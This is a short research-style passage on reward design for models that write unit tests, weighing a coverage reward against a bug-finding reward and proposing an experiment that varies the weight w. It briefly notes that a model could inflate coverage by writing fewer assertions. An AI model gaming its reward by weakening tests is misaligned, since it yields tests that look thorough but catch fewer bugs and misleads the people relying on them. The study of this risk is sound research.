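A coverage reward can help even when a model already gets a reward for finding bugs, as it did with RLF. But RLF wrote no assertions, so it could not raise its coverage by writing fewer of them.

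For a model that writes unit tests for small functions, the argument for setting *w* to 0 seems stronger, provided there is enough compute to run the mutants. But Huang and colleagues did not train a version with coverage in the reward. To compare the two options directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with *w* at 0 and one with a small positive *w*, and count how many unseen real bugs each catches.
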